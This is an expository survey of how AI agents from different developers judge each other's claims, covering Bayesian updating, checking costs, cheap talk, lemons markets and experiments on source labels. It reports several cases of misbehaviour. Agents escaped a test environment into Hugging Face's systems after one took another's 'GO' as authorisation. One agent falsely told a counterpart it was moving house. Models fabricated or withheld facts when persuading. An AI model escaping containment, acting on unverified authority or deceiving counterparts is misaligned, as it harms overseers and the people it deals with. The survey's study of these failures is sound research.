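# How AI agents from different developers judge each other's credibility

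## AI agents, their developers and the claims they make to each other

An AI agent is a program that runs on a language model, acts over several steps and exchanges messages with other programs or with people. The model's developer is the company or group that trained it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or DeepSeek. As agents on different developers' models start to work and trade with each other, they make claims about the world, the work they have finished, and what they are and can do. The agent that makes a claim is the speaker, and the agent that receives it is the listener. How far a listener should believe a speaker is a separate question from how far it does.

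Suppose a woman's coffee machine has broken, and her agent writes to a shop's agent that runs on a different developer's model. The shop's agent replies that the same machine is in stock, that it has refunded the broken one, that it can deliver a new one by Friday, and that the manufacturer has authorised the shop to sell it. Her agent has to decide what to do about each of these four claims, which all came in one fluent paragraph.

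The example is hypothetical, but agents already trade. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long classifieds market in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and no human stepped in once bargaining began. Every agent ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models, so none dealt with another developer's model. In ordinary retail, *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a 15-fold rise in AI shopping orders on the e-commerce platform Shopify. It also reports tests by the firm QAwerk that found product data, checkout and refunds unready for agents. Shops disagree about how much access to give these agents. Amazon blocks outside ones, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

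### Four kinds of claim

"In stock" is a claim about the world, so its truth does not depend on who makes it, and the buyer's agent may be able to check it elsewhere, such as on the shop's product page. An honest agent can still get it wrong, because it is probably repeating what a stock database returned. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) identifies failed tool calls and noisy tool data as sources of error unrelated to the model's own knowledge.

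The statement that a refund has been issued is a claim about work done. The agent making it is reporting its own act, and for a while may hold the only record of it. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a widely supported standard for passing tasks between agents, such a report can contain very little. A task in A2A ends in one of four states, including "completed". In a sample server in *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), the remote agent's own code posts that state as its last step, with the text "Done!". The notification that reaches the client can consist of two ID numbers and the state. The client may also receive the product of the work, which it can inspect, but a refund gives it nothing to inspect until the money arrives.

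An agent that says it will deliver by Friday is making a claim about its ability. No present fact can prove or disprove the claim, and the best evidence is how often the agent has delivered the same kind of work on time before.

The last claim, that the manufacturer has authorised the shop, concerns identity or authority, meaning who the speaker is, whom it acts for and what it may do. The listener cannot verify this from the message alone, since an impostor could write the same words, so somebody else has to confirm it. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which nobody did. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a group of OpenAI's internal models got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure.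 Another agent then wrote "GO" on a message board the agents shared and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code. All of these agents came from one developer, so this error can occur even when the agents' developers do not differ.

A speaker can be wrong on one kind of claim and right on another. During a Project Deal conversation to arrange for someone to spend a day with an employee's dog, one agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. This was false, and Anthropic suspects that the model had slipped into the role of a human chatting online. The arrangement was still sound, and the humans and the dog met as planned. A listener that dismissed everything the agent wrote after the false claim would have missed that arrangement.

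### Credibility and its calibration

So it makes little sense to ask how credible an agent is without adding "about what". Credibility is the probability that a speaker's claim of a given kind is true, given what the listener can know. In symbols:

credibility = P(claim is true | speaker, kind of claim, listener's information)

A listener might reasonably have 98% confidence in what the shop's agent says about stock and 70% in what it says about refunds. *Real-Time Trust Verification for Safe Agentic Actions using TrustBench* (2026) describes a system that keeps a separate profile for each agent in each domain, because an agent can be well calibrated on facts and overconfident about its citations. The listener's confidence also changes as the listener learns more, and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the change.

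Credibility calibration is the match between how much a listener relies on a speaker's claims and how often those claims are true. Over-crediting means relying on a speaker more than its record of true claims warrants, and under-crediting means relying on it less. Made-up numbers show the difference. Each of these listeners accepts 100 claims and puts 90% confidence in every one:

| Listener | Confidence | True claims out of 100 | Confidence minus share true |
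|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 90 | 0 points |
| Over-crediting | 90% | 70 | +20 points |
| Under-crediting | 90% | 98 | −8 points |

The over-crediting listener is 90% confident in each of 100 claims, so it expects 10 to be false, but 30 are. No single false claim would reveal this overconfidence, because a listener with 90% confidence should sometimes be wrong. Detecting it requires a series of claims and someone who knows which were true.

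A good listener also needs to tell true claims from false ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. Suppose that 70 of every 100 claims in some marketplace are true. A listener that assigns each claim a 70% probability of being true is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which 30 to reject.

Most research on calibration in language models concerns a model's confidence in its own output, not its confidence in another agent's claims. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) defines calibration as an agent's ability to express confidence that reflects its actual performance, and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats miscalibration as a systematic mismatch between a model's confidence and reality. By these definitions, an agent can be calibrated even when another agent misjudges its claims. For example, if the shop's agent marks its delivery dates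 as 70% likely and is right 70% of the time, it is calibrated, but a buyer's agent that records those dates as certain is over-crediting it.

Believing a claim is different from relying on it. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) borrows from psychology the distinction between finding a partner trustworthy and being willing to depend on it. A listener can reasonably check a reliable partner when a mistake would cause a very large loss, or skip checking an unreliable one when the result could not change its decision. In one of the paper's simulated scenarios, a test of a junior source costs 0.30 units and lowers the expected later loss by only 0.046, yet six of the seven models studied bought the test. Checking a claim therefore does not prove that the listener disbelieves it. To judge from a listener's behavior whether it is calibrated, a researcher has to know the price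 of a check and the loss a mistake would cause.

### Why different developers matter

An agent's operator, the person or firm that deploys it, is often not its developer. For example, a shop can rent a model from Google and give it the shop's name. A model family is one developer's line of related models, such as Claude, and a snapshot is one dated release within a family. One of the models Robinson and colleagues tested is "DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731", whose last four digits mark the date.

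Even when an agent truthfully names its developer, its behaviour can vary a lot depending on which of the developer's models it runs on. Anthropic ran its market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs it assigned people at random to Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold one person's broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. People whose agents ran on the weaker model did not notice that they had done worse. On a seven-point scale where 4 is even-handed, the average fairness rating was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. These results show that models from one developer can differ in how well they bargain, though not that they differ in honesty.

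Agents from different developers differ in more ways. Their developers train them on different data and by different methods. Operators then add system prompts (standing instructions that the other side does not see), connect different tools and have their own interests. A shop, for example, earns money when the buyer's agent believes that a delivery will arrive on time. How much each of these differences matters has to be measured, and the results may be counterintuitive. In a friendly market among Anthropic employees, some told their agents to bargain hard. Once the analysts allowed for the higher asking prices these employees had set, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on what their items sold for. The choice of model mattered much more. This result may not apply to a company that instructs its agent to be less than truthful for profit.

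When one company runs both agents, an engineer can check both logs to find out whether a refund went through. When two companies run them, each can see only its own records, so the buyer's operator can read the message about the refund but not the shop's payment records. The agents' developers may never hear of the dispute. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers build and test AI systems in isolation although those systems will soon interact. They list private information and the difficulty of establishing trust or a reputation among the causes of failure.

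Robinson and colleagues had an adviser running on OpenAI's GPT-5 send suggestions to agents running on six models, each from a different developer. In the shopping task, the agent had to pick the best deal from four real online listings and avoid a scam. When the adviser was instructed to mislead, the agents' success rate fell by 46 percentage points on average. In all three of the study's tasks, the researchers also asked the models to score the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal) before continuing. Bad advice averaged −0.47 and good advice 0.54, so the models could tell the difference but often followed the bad advice anyway. This is over-crediting, and some of it occurred between models from different developers. The study cannot show that the difference in developer caused it, because there was only one adviser model and the agents knew it only as an external adviser.

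### What an agent can learn about a peer

The receiving agent can always read a message's text, but the sender controls all of it. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents built on language models treat all incoming messages equally, without weighing whether they are trustworthy. The scores that Robinson and colleagues collected suggest a narrower fault, that the models can judge a message's trustworthiness when asked but otherwise tend not to act on that judgment.

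A message usually comes with a name or header, which may be supplied by the sender's software or by the orchestrator, the program that assigns work to agents and passes messages between them. A name such as "Gemini shopping agent" is a provenance signal, meaning information about the origin of an agent or message, but it takes no effort to type.

An agent card is a more formal version, a machine-readable file at a fixed web address that other agents can fetch before they make contact. In Ghumare's fullest example, the card gives the agent's name, a description, the organisation that provides it, its skills and the addresses where it takes requests. Two of his three sample cards omit the provider. Other agents use the list of skills to decide whether to send work, and Ghumare calls the examples in it "closer to product copy than to documentation". The card deliberately leaves out the agent's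 model, tools, memory and plan. An early specification of A2A lists "opaque execution" among its principles, so that agents can cooperate without exposing their internal workings. The buyer's agent can therefore read a valid card and still not know which developer's model it is dealing with. A publisher can sign its card, but a signature verifies only where the card came from, not whether the agent has the skills listed.

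Memory of past dealings is better evidence. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) reports that most of the models tested could identify the most reliable peer from a history of interactions more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions, and that the leading models did so over 85% of the time on a much harder set. Agents meeting for the first time have no such history, and an operator can replace the model behind a familiar name without telling anyone.

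Third parties can rate agents' credibility. He et al. built a monitor that scores every message between agents and keeps a dated record for each sender, which it can use to calculate how often that sender breaks a given standard. An agent that relies on such a record must also judge the credibility of whoever keeps it.

### Earlier work on trust

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says it will, or will reciprocate, even when it could gain by defecting. The paper distinguishes individual-level trust, where an agent forms beliefs about its partner, from system-level trust, where the rules make dishonesty unprofitable. An agent can form its beliefs from direct dealings, other agents' reports or what it knows of the partner's motives.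 The paper also notes that a cheat in an open system can escape any record of its past conduct by leaving and returning under a new identity.

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, a psychology paper on how people filter what they hear, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that people can trust others while staying vigilant, and that vigilance rules out only blind trust. Pedestrians, for example, can walk calmly through a crowd because everyone is watching out for everyone else. People are vigilant towards both the content of a message and its source, and a good source has to be both competent and benevolent. Whether a source meets these conditions can depend on the topic and the situation. You might trust a friend's judgement of Japanese prints, but not when she is selling you one. Judging each case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression of the source. Sperber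 (2013), in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, argues against the philosopher Kourken Michaelian that hearers' vigilance is largely what keeps speakers honest. If something similar holds for agents, a credulous agent harms more than its own user, because it removes a reason for operators to deploy honest agents.

### The kinds of evidence

Theorists can calculate how much belief a claim deserves under stated assumptions about the speaker. To find out what models do, researchers have changed the name on a message while keeping its text the same, had models grade the work of other developers' models, and given agents a track record from which to learn who is reliable. They have also measured how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, and how well one model predicts another's errors. Simulations add dishonest agents, with and without reputation scores. Observations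 of working systems are less controlled but involve real tasks. Technical tests check whether an agent's identity and provenance signals resist forgery, and protocols and standards documents specify which of those signals agents are supposed to exchange.

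## Theory: how far one agent should believe another

Suppose a firm's agent hires a second agent, which runs on another developer's model, to fix a bug, and the second agent reports that "the tests pass". Bayes' rule gives how strongly the first agent should believe this, based on three numbers: the probability, before the report, that such a fix would work, how often the second agent reports a pass when the tests pass, and how often it reports a pass when they fail.

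### Updating on a claim

Say that 60% of fixes for bugs like this one work. The prior probability is then 0.60, and the prior odds are 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Say also that the speaker reports a pass 95% of the time when the tests pass and 40% of the time when they fail. The ratio of those two rates, 0.95/0.40 = 2.375, is the likelihood ratio. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

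Here that gives 1.5 × 2.375 = 3.56. Odds of 3.56 to 1 are a probability of 3.56/4.56, or about 0.78.

A rise from 0.60 to 0.78 may seem small for a speaker that so rarely misses a pass. The 40% is what limits it. An agent that reported a pass every single time would never miss one, but its likelihood ratio would be 1 and its reports would be worthless. So the listener most needs to know how often the speaker reports success after failing, and an error there changes the answer a lot:

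| Listener's estimate of how often the speaker reports a pass when the tests fail | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the tests pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (over-crediting) | 9.5 | 0.93 |
| 40% (correct) | 2.375 | 0.78 |
| 80% (under-crediting) | 1.19 | 0.64 |

All three listeners read the same message and applied the same rule without a slip.

The listener should believe the same speaker much more when it reports bad news. If it always reports either a pass or a failure, it reports a failure 5% of the time when the tests pass and 60% of the time when they fail. A report that the tests fail therefore lowers the listener's probability that they pass from 0.60 to 0.11. A single trust score for the agent would hide this difference between its good and bad news.

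### When to check

The listener could run the tests itself. Suppose that this costs 1 and always gives the right answer, and that acting on a false report costs 10. A listener that accepts the report with belief p expects to lose 10 × (1 − p). It should check when that exceeds 1, which is when p is below 0.90. In general:

check when belief < 1 − (cost of checking / loss from accepting a false claim)

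The calibrated listener puts the probability that a claim is true at 0.78 and expects to lose 2.2 by accepting it, so it checks the claim instead, at a loss of 1. The over-crediting listener puts the probability at 0.93, expects to lose only 0.7, and skips the check. Its true expected loss is still 2.2, so on average it loses about 1.2 more per claim than the calibrated listener.

The under-crediting listener, at 0.64, checks too, so its error does no harm. With a better speaker, it would lose by checking when it should accept. If a claim deserves a belief of 0.95 and the listener gives it 0.85, the listener loses 1 by checking to avoid an expected loss of 0.5. Miscalibration only does harm here when it puts the listener on the wrong side of the threshold. The threshold also assumes that rejecting the claim unchecked is a poor option. If the firm could discard the fix and start again at little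 loss, that might be better than checking.

### More than one speaker

A third agent now says that the tests pass. If it has the same error rates and looked at the code independently, the listener multiplies the odds by 2.375 again and reaches a probability of 0.89. A fourth such agent would bring it to 0.95. But if the third agent only repeated the second agent's message, it would have said the same thing whether or not the tests passed, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the listener should stay at 0.78. A listener that mistakes one report and two copies for three independent reports reaches 0.95 and skips a check it should make.

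Most real cases lie somewhere between independence and copying. Two agents may have read the same faulty log, or their developers may have trained them on much of the same text, and how far the errors of different developers' models coincide has to be measured. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard formula for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed, with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between any two. In that case k speakers are worth

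k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three speakers are worth 1.5 and ten are worth 1.8. No number of them is ever worth more than 2.

Shao and colleagues calculated exactly how much agreeing yes-or-no reports from one source are worth in an artificial setting where each report is right 65% of the time. Three such reports are worth three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies.

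To use these figures, a listener has to know how its speakers are related. Comparing their messages may not reveal this, so the listener needs to know where each speaker got its information. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), which studies duplicated news, found that embedding models, which score how similar two texts are, rate independent reports of an event as nearly as close to the original report as rewrites of that report.

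### Learning from a speaker's record

The simplest way to estimate an agent's credibility is to count how many of its claims prove true and how many prove false. The listener starts with a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate, with both parameters set to 1. This treats every rate of true claims from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The listener then adds 1 to the first parameter for each true claim and 1 to the second for each false one. The estimate is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two.

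After nine true claims and one false, the parameters are 10 and 2, and the estimate is 10/12, or 0.83. This is below the observed 90% because the uniform start counts as one imaginary true claim and one imaginary false one. The estimate is also still very uncertain after ten claims, with a standard deviation of 0.10. After 90 true claims and 10 false ones, the estimate is 0.89, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

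The count estimates how often the speaker's claims are true, which depends partly on how hard its tasks were, so a record built on easy tasks overstates an agent's credibility on hard ones. If the speaker in the example moves to harder bugs, where only 30% of fixes work, a listener should give its reports of a pass a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.78, even though its error rates are the same.

An unannounced model update does more damage. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 claims, of which 900 were true, and its operator then replaces the model with one whose claims are true half the time. After ten more claims, five of them false, the listener's estimate of the agent's reliability is still close to 0.90. If the earlier record had been only nine true claims and one false, the same ten claims would have lowered the estimate to 0.68. The longer the old model's record, the longer the listener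 overestimates the new one. The listener could give old outcomes less weight or restart the estimate at each new version, but restarting requires someone to announce the change.

A listener that combines the count with the checking rule stops checking once its belief passes 0.90. It then no longer finds out which claims were false, unless the failures show up by themselves. It therefore needs to check a few claims at random, even from speakers it trusts.

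### Speakers with motives

So far we have treated the speaker's error rates as fixed, but a speaker that benefits from being believed can choose them. It can report more often that tests passed when they failed, and it gains most from doing this with the listeners who believe it most.

Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, does not bind the sender, and nobody can enforce its truth. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the classic results that cheap talk always permits a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and listeners ignore them, but can be informative when the two sides' interests are close enough. For example, a seller that wants to make the sale regardless of quality will always describe the goods as excellent, so the buyer learns nothing from the description.

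In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled communication between a sender and a receiver whose interests partly align. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) turned their model into a test for language models. The sender sees a number between 0 and 1, such as the quality of some goods, and reports it to the receiver. The receiver wants to act on the true number, while the sender wants it to act on a number that is higher by a bias b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the number acted on and the one it wanted. Exact reports cannot last, because if the receiver takes them at face value, the sender gains by adding b.

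Vague reports can remain credible in equilibrium. With a bias of b = 0.12, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, "low" for values up to 0.26 and "high" for everything above. The receiver acts on the midpoints, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender whose true value is exactly 0.26 wants the receiver to act on 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both midpoints, so it is indifferent between the two messages. Senders with lower values prefer "low" and those with higher values prefer "high", so no sender gains by lying. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages. At a bias of 0.25 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the receiver learns nothing from the message.

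Hasani Balyani and colleagues ran eight language models as senders, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that they revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

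A listener that knows the bias b can subtract it and recover the truth, while one that takes the figure as stated is wrong by exactly b. This is only partly encouraging, because the receiver in the study was a statistical procedure that had already learned to correct for the exaggeration, and vagueness gives no advantage against such a receiver. We don't yet know how the models would behave where vagueness does give an advantage.

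### Capability claims as a market for lemons

A similar problem affects a whole market when agents advertise their skills to strangers. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies the economist George Akerlof's 1970 argument that buyers who cannot tell good products from bad will pay only for average quality, which drives the good products out of the market.

The players are sellers, which advertise a skill, and buyers, which delegate tasks. Sellers are either reliable or unreliable. In Mittal's illustration, a reliable seller completes 92% of tasks correctly and an unreliable one 55%. Each seller knows its own type, but buyers see only the advertisement. A seller's payoff is the price it receives minus its costs, and the price rises with how reliable buyers think the seller is. The gain from overclaiming, g, is the price for a seller that buyers think is reliable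 minus the price for one they think is unreliable.

If advertisements are free and nobody checks them, buyers cannot use them to tell the two types of seller apart. Every seller would copy any wording that earned a higher price, so buyers would learn nothing from it. With equal numbers of each type, buyers should expect 73.5% from every seller. Becoming reliable costs money and no longer raises the price, so sellers stop paying for it, and the market falls to 55%.

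A test or credential can prevent this if it is harder for an unreliable seller to pass. Suppose it costs a reliable seller h and an unreliable one h + c, where c is the extra cost of faking. The reliable seller takes the test if h is no more than g, and the unreliable seller stays away if h + c is more than g. The two types separate when both conditions hold. If the test is free for reliable sellers, this only requires c > g. The market then switches at c = g, where an unreliable seller is indifferent between faking and honesty. With g = 0.37, c must be more than 0.37 if the test is free for reliable sellers, or more than 0.27 if it costs them 0.10.

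Reputation can supply part of c, because a seller that buyers catch overclaiming loses future business. Mittal puts this loss at roughly

[d / (1 − d)] × p × g

where d is how much the seller values the next period relative to this one and p is the chance of detection in each period. With d = 0.9, a 20% chance of detection makes the loss 1.8g, which is enough to deter overclaiming by itself. A 5% chance makes it 0.45g, which is not. A seller that can return under a new name loses nothing at all. Mittal also proposes that a change of model should cancel the evidence gathered on the old one, which would deal with silent updates if operators declared them.

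The paper also covers delegation chains, in which one agent passes work to a second, which passes part of it to a third. If every step has to be right and errors are independent, the reliabilities multiply. Three agents that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct result only 61% of the time. Five agents from the collapsed market, at 55% each, manage 5%. A check at each step that catches a share v of its errors raises that step's reliability from r to

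1 − (1 − r)(1 − v)

With half of the errors caught, each 85% agent reaches 92.5% and the three-agent chain reaches 79%.

Correlated errors make a vote among agents less useful, because the agents tend to be wrong together, but they make a chain more reliable, because failures that fall on the same tasks spoil fewer results. If three 85% agents all failed on exactly the same tasks, the chain would be right 85% of the time, instead of the 61% expected if their failures were independent. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, a buyer can only say that the chain is right at least 55% of the time.

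Mittal's results are theorems, and the simulation uses invented parameters and no language models, so neither shows that real agent markets are collapsing. The theorems also assume that sellers know their own quality and overclaim for profit, yet Mittal describes the typical overclaim as an honest report of a mistaken self-belief. No penalty deters an agent that sincerely believes it can do the work. It will take the test, which helps only if the agent fails. For such agents, the test's accuracy matters more than whether c exceeds g.

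### MixTalk: some claims checkable, some not

In cheap talk, the listener can verify nothing. Disclosure games are the opposite extreme, since every message must be consistent with the truth, though it may be vague. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) shows that a sender sometimes does better under cheap talk and sometimes under disclosure. The coffee machine example in the previous section falls between the two, because the buyer's agent could look up the stock but not the delivery date.

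*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces MixTalk, a game in which a sender makes some claims that the receiver can check and some that it can't. The sender knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, each scored from 0 to 4. Half of the facts are checkable. The sender chooses which facts to state and what value to report for each, and adds a short persuasive note. The receiver can pay to check between two and eight claims, depending on the version, and then estimates the value of every fact.

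The receiver earns more for accurate estimates and loses some reward for each check. On some facts the sender earns more when the receiver's estimate is accurate, and on others when the estimate is high. The sender loses some reward for each claim it states. If a fully reliable check contradicts one of those claims, the sender loses its whole reward for persuasion in that round. Both sides know these rules, each other's incentives and how the facts are correlated.

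Five models from four developers took part: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played both roles against every model, including itself. These are the receivers' results in the 12-fact version:

| Receiver | Accuracy of estimates | Cost of checks | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
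| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

The payoff is accuracy minus the cost of checks, apart from rounding. Accuracy hardly varies, so almost all of the difference between the best and worst receivers comes from what they spent on checks. GPT-4.1-mini spent more than three times as much as GPT-5-mini, but its estimates were no better. In terms of the threshold above, these models differed mainly in deciding when a check was worth its cost.

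The receivers also believed too little of what they were told. GPT-5-mini, the best receiver in this version, was told the true value but answered with a different one on facts that carried 22% of the weight in its score. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figure was 5%.

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that models that are better at persuading as senders tend to be worse at judging as receivers. Kimi K2 Thinking persuaded well and judged poorly, and Gemini 3 Flash did the opposite. But GPT-4.1-mini was weak in both roles, and five models are too few to establish a trade-off.

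The researchers replayed the game between Grok as sender and GPT-5-mini as receiver under two other sets of rules, to see how checking affects the sender. Under cheap talk, where claims carried no penalty and the receiver could not check them, Grok fabricated and exaggerated far more than in the original game. Under full disclosure, where the receiver saw the truth of every fact Grok chose to state, Grok mostly stopped fabricating and left out unfavourable facts instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate under full disclosure and least accurate under cheap talk.

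This contrasts with the near-honest senders that Hasani Balyani and colleagues observed. The two studies used different models and games, and MixTalk's senders were instructed to persuade. They also had a story to tell and many facts to choose from, while the other study's senders had one number to report. Until someone runs the same models in both games, a listener has little reason to assume that an unchecked agent will be as honest as those that reported a single number.

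The researchers gave Grok, as the receiver, a small amount of advice: a spending cap and statistics on how often the best receivers had checked each kind of claim. In the 24-fact version, this advice reduced the cost of its checks by 19% and raised its payoff by 6%, without making its estimates less accurate.

### Which assumptions real agents break

The update rule assumes that a listener changes its belief more when the speaker is more reliable. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested this by giving models four-option questions along with a suggested answer from a source of stated accuracy. If the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, a Bayesian listener's odds on the suggested answer should be 361 times higher. They were about 4.3 times higher for a Qwen model and 1.5 times higher for a Gemma model. A source that is right 25% of the time on four-option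 questions does no better than chance and should have no effect, but both models moved towards its answer, even when the stated accuracy was zero. Both models have only a few billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models behind most commercial agents.

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, found a similar weakness in larger models, up to GPT-5. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them what figure a named news site had given. The models changed their answers more for the more reliable of two sites only 51% or 52% of the time. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models did no better.

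The problem was partly that the models misjudged the sites. Their reliability ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a composite of established ratings. The models also made limited use of their own ratings, which had a correlation of 0.46 with the size of their updates. Asking for a rating first still helped. An unfamiliar agent may be harder to judge than a news site, because a model has probably read a good deal about a well-known newspaper.

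Models seem to discount hearsay. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models the same sentence either as something they had learned or as something "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, which included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models' probabilities moved 2 to 9 percentage points less for the hearsay. Nobody knows how much these sentences should change a model's probabilities, so the discount may be too small or too large.

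Bayes' rule also requires a listener to give its own prior full weight, which is 1. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models gave their priors weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems. In the running example, a listener with good reason to think the fix would fail might start with a 0.10 probability that it works. The report of a pass should raise that to 0.21, but a listener that gave its prior a weight of 0.4 would reach 0.50. The models were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was one they were likely to give themselves. If two developers' models share a mistake, the listener is therefore more likely to accept that mistake from the speaker than other wrong answers.

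Checking helps only if the listener acts on the result, and the checking rule assumes that it will. Kawada and Kellis had models judge proposed answers in one trial and use them in another. On some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected. The agents that took bad shopping advice in the previous section showed the same gap between judging and acting.

Models often mistake repetition for evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that repeating a less credible source's claim can reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models give too much weight to multiple medical papers about the same trial, even when they can recognise the overlap.

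Shao and colleagues show that telling a model to count each source once can make its answers worse. They gave models puzzles with two sources and three reports from each, and stated in the prompt how reliable the reports were and how strongly they depended on each other. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 puzzles, and their answers got worse. Their error rose by almost exactly the amount that counting each source once introduces, which means that their answers without the instruction had been nearly perfect. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies.

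So at least two recent models can do this arithmetic when given the numbers, but agents that meet through today's protocols don't receive those numbers. As Mittal points out, an A2A agent card has no field for how often the agent is right.

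## Experiments that change the name shown on an agent's message

In one kind of experiment, a researcher gives a model a yes-or-no question and adds to the prompt that "a domain expert" answered no. The researcher then runs the same prompt with "an LLM" (a large language model) in place of "a domain expert". If the model accepts the answer more often with one name than the other, the name caused the difference, because nothing else changed. Other researchers keep the agents and their task the same and shuffle the labels, so that an agent running on Google's Gemma may appear to its peers as Alibaba's Qwen.

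These experiments measure how much weight a listener gives to a name. They cannot show on their own that the weight is wrong, because a name can carry real information. For example, it is sensible to believe a doctor over a stranger about a rash. To conclude that a listener gives a name too much credit, the researcher also has to know how reliable the named speakers are.

### Human experts and other models

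Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions: 300 about short passages, 300 that needed several steps of reasoning and 300 about moral judgements. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. In the prompts, the researchers also told the models that one, three, five or nine friends, human experts or other LLMs had all given the same answer. They invented these sources and chose their answer at random, so it was right about half the time whichever source was named.

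The models followed wrong answers from experts much more often than wrong answers from other models. These are the rates when nine sources agreed:

| Questions | Followed nine wrong experts | Followed nine wrong LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

The rates for friends were within about two percentage points of those for other LLMs. These rates include mistakes the models would have made anyway. Without advice, they got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so nine wrong LLMs added only about 5 percentage points to the error rate, while nine wrong experts added about 25.

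The results could equally mean that the models trust experts too much or that they trust other models too little. The experiment measures how much the models trust a name before they have any evidence about the speaker. It cannot show how much trust would have been right, because the prompt did not give the sources' accuracy or say whether they were independent. For example, suppose a listener is 88% sure of its own answer, and nine sources who are each right 65% of the time all disagree with it. If their errors are independent, the odds are about 36 to 1 that the sources are right and the listener should switch, but if all nine are copies of one source, it should keep its own answer.

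In a second experiment, one human and one LLM gave the models opposite answers. The models changed their original answer in 4% to 13% of cases. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of those changes were to the expert's answer. When the human was a friend, 60% to 72% were to the LLM's answer. So the models ranked another LLM well below an expert but somewhat above a friend.

Counting changed answers understates the influence of other models. For Llama, Bajaj and Tiganj could also see the probability it gave each answer. On the reading questions, nine wrong answers labelled as coming from experts typically multiplied Llama's odds on the wrong answer by about 2,900. The factor was about 40 when the label was LLMs and about 10 when it was friends. Even after a 40-fold increase, Llama often kept its original answer because it had given that answer such a high probability to begin with.

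The preference for human experts may also depend on how the researcher asks. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but tended to bet on the algorithm after seeing examples of both at work. The study included GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, which are now old.

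### An agent's own answer and a peer's

The right weight to give another agent's answer is known in one case. If two agents run on the same model with the same instructions and disagree, neither is more likely to be right, so each should give the other's answer the same weight as its own.

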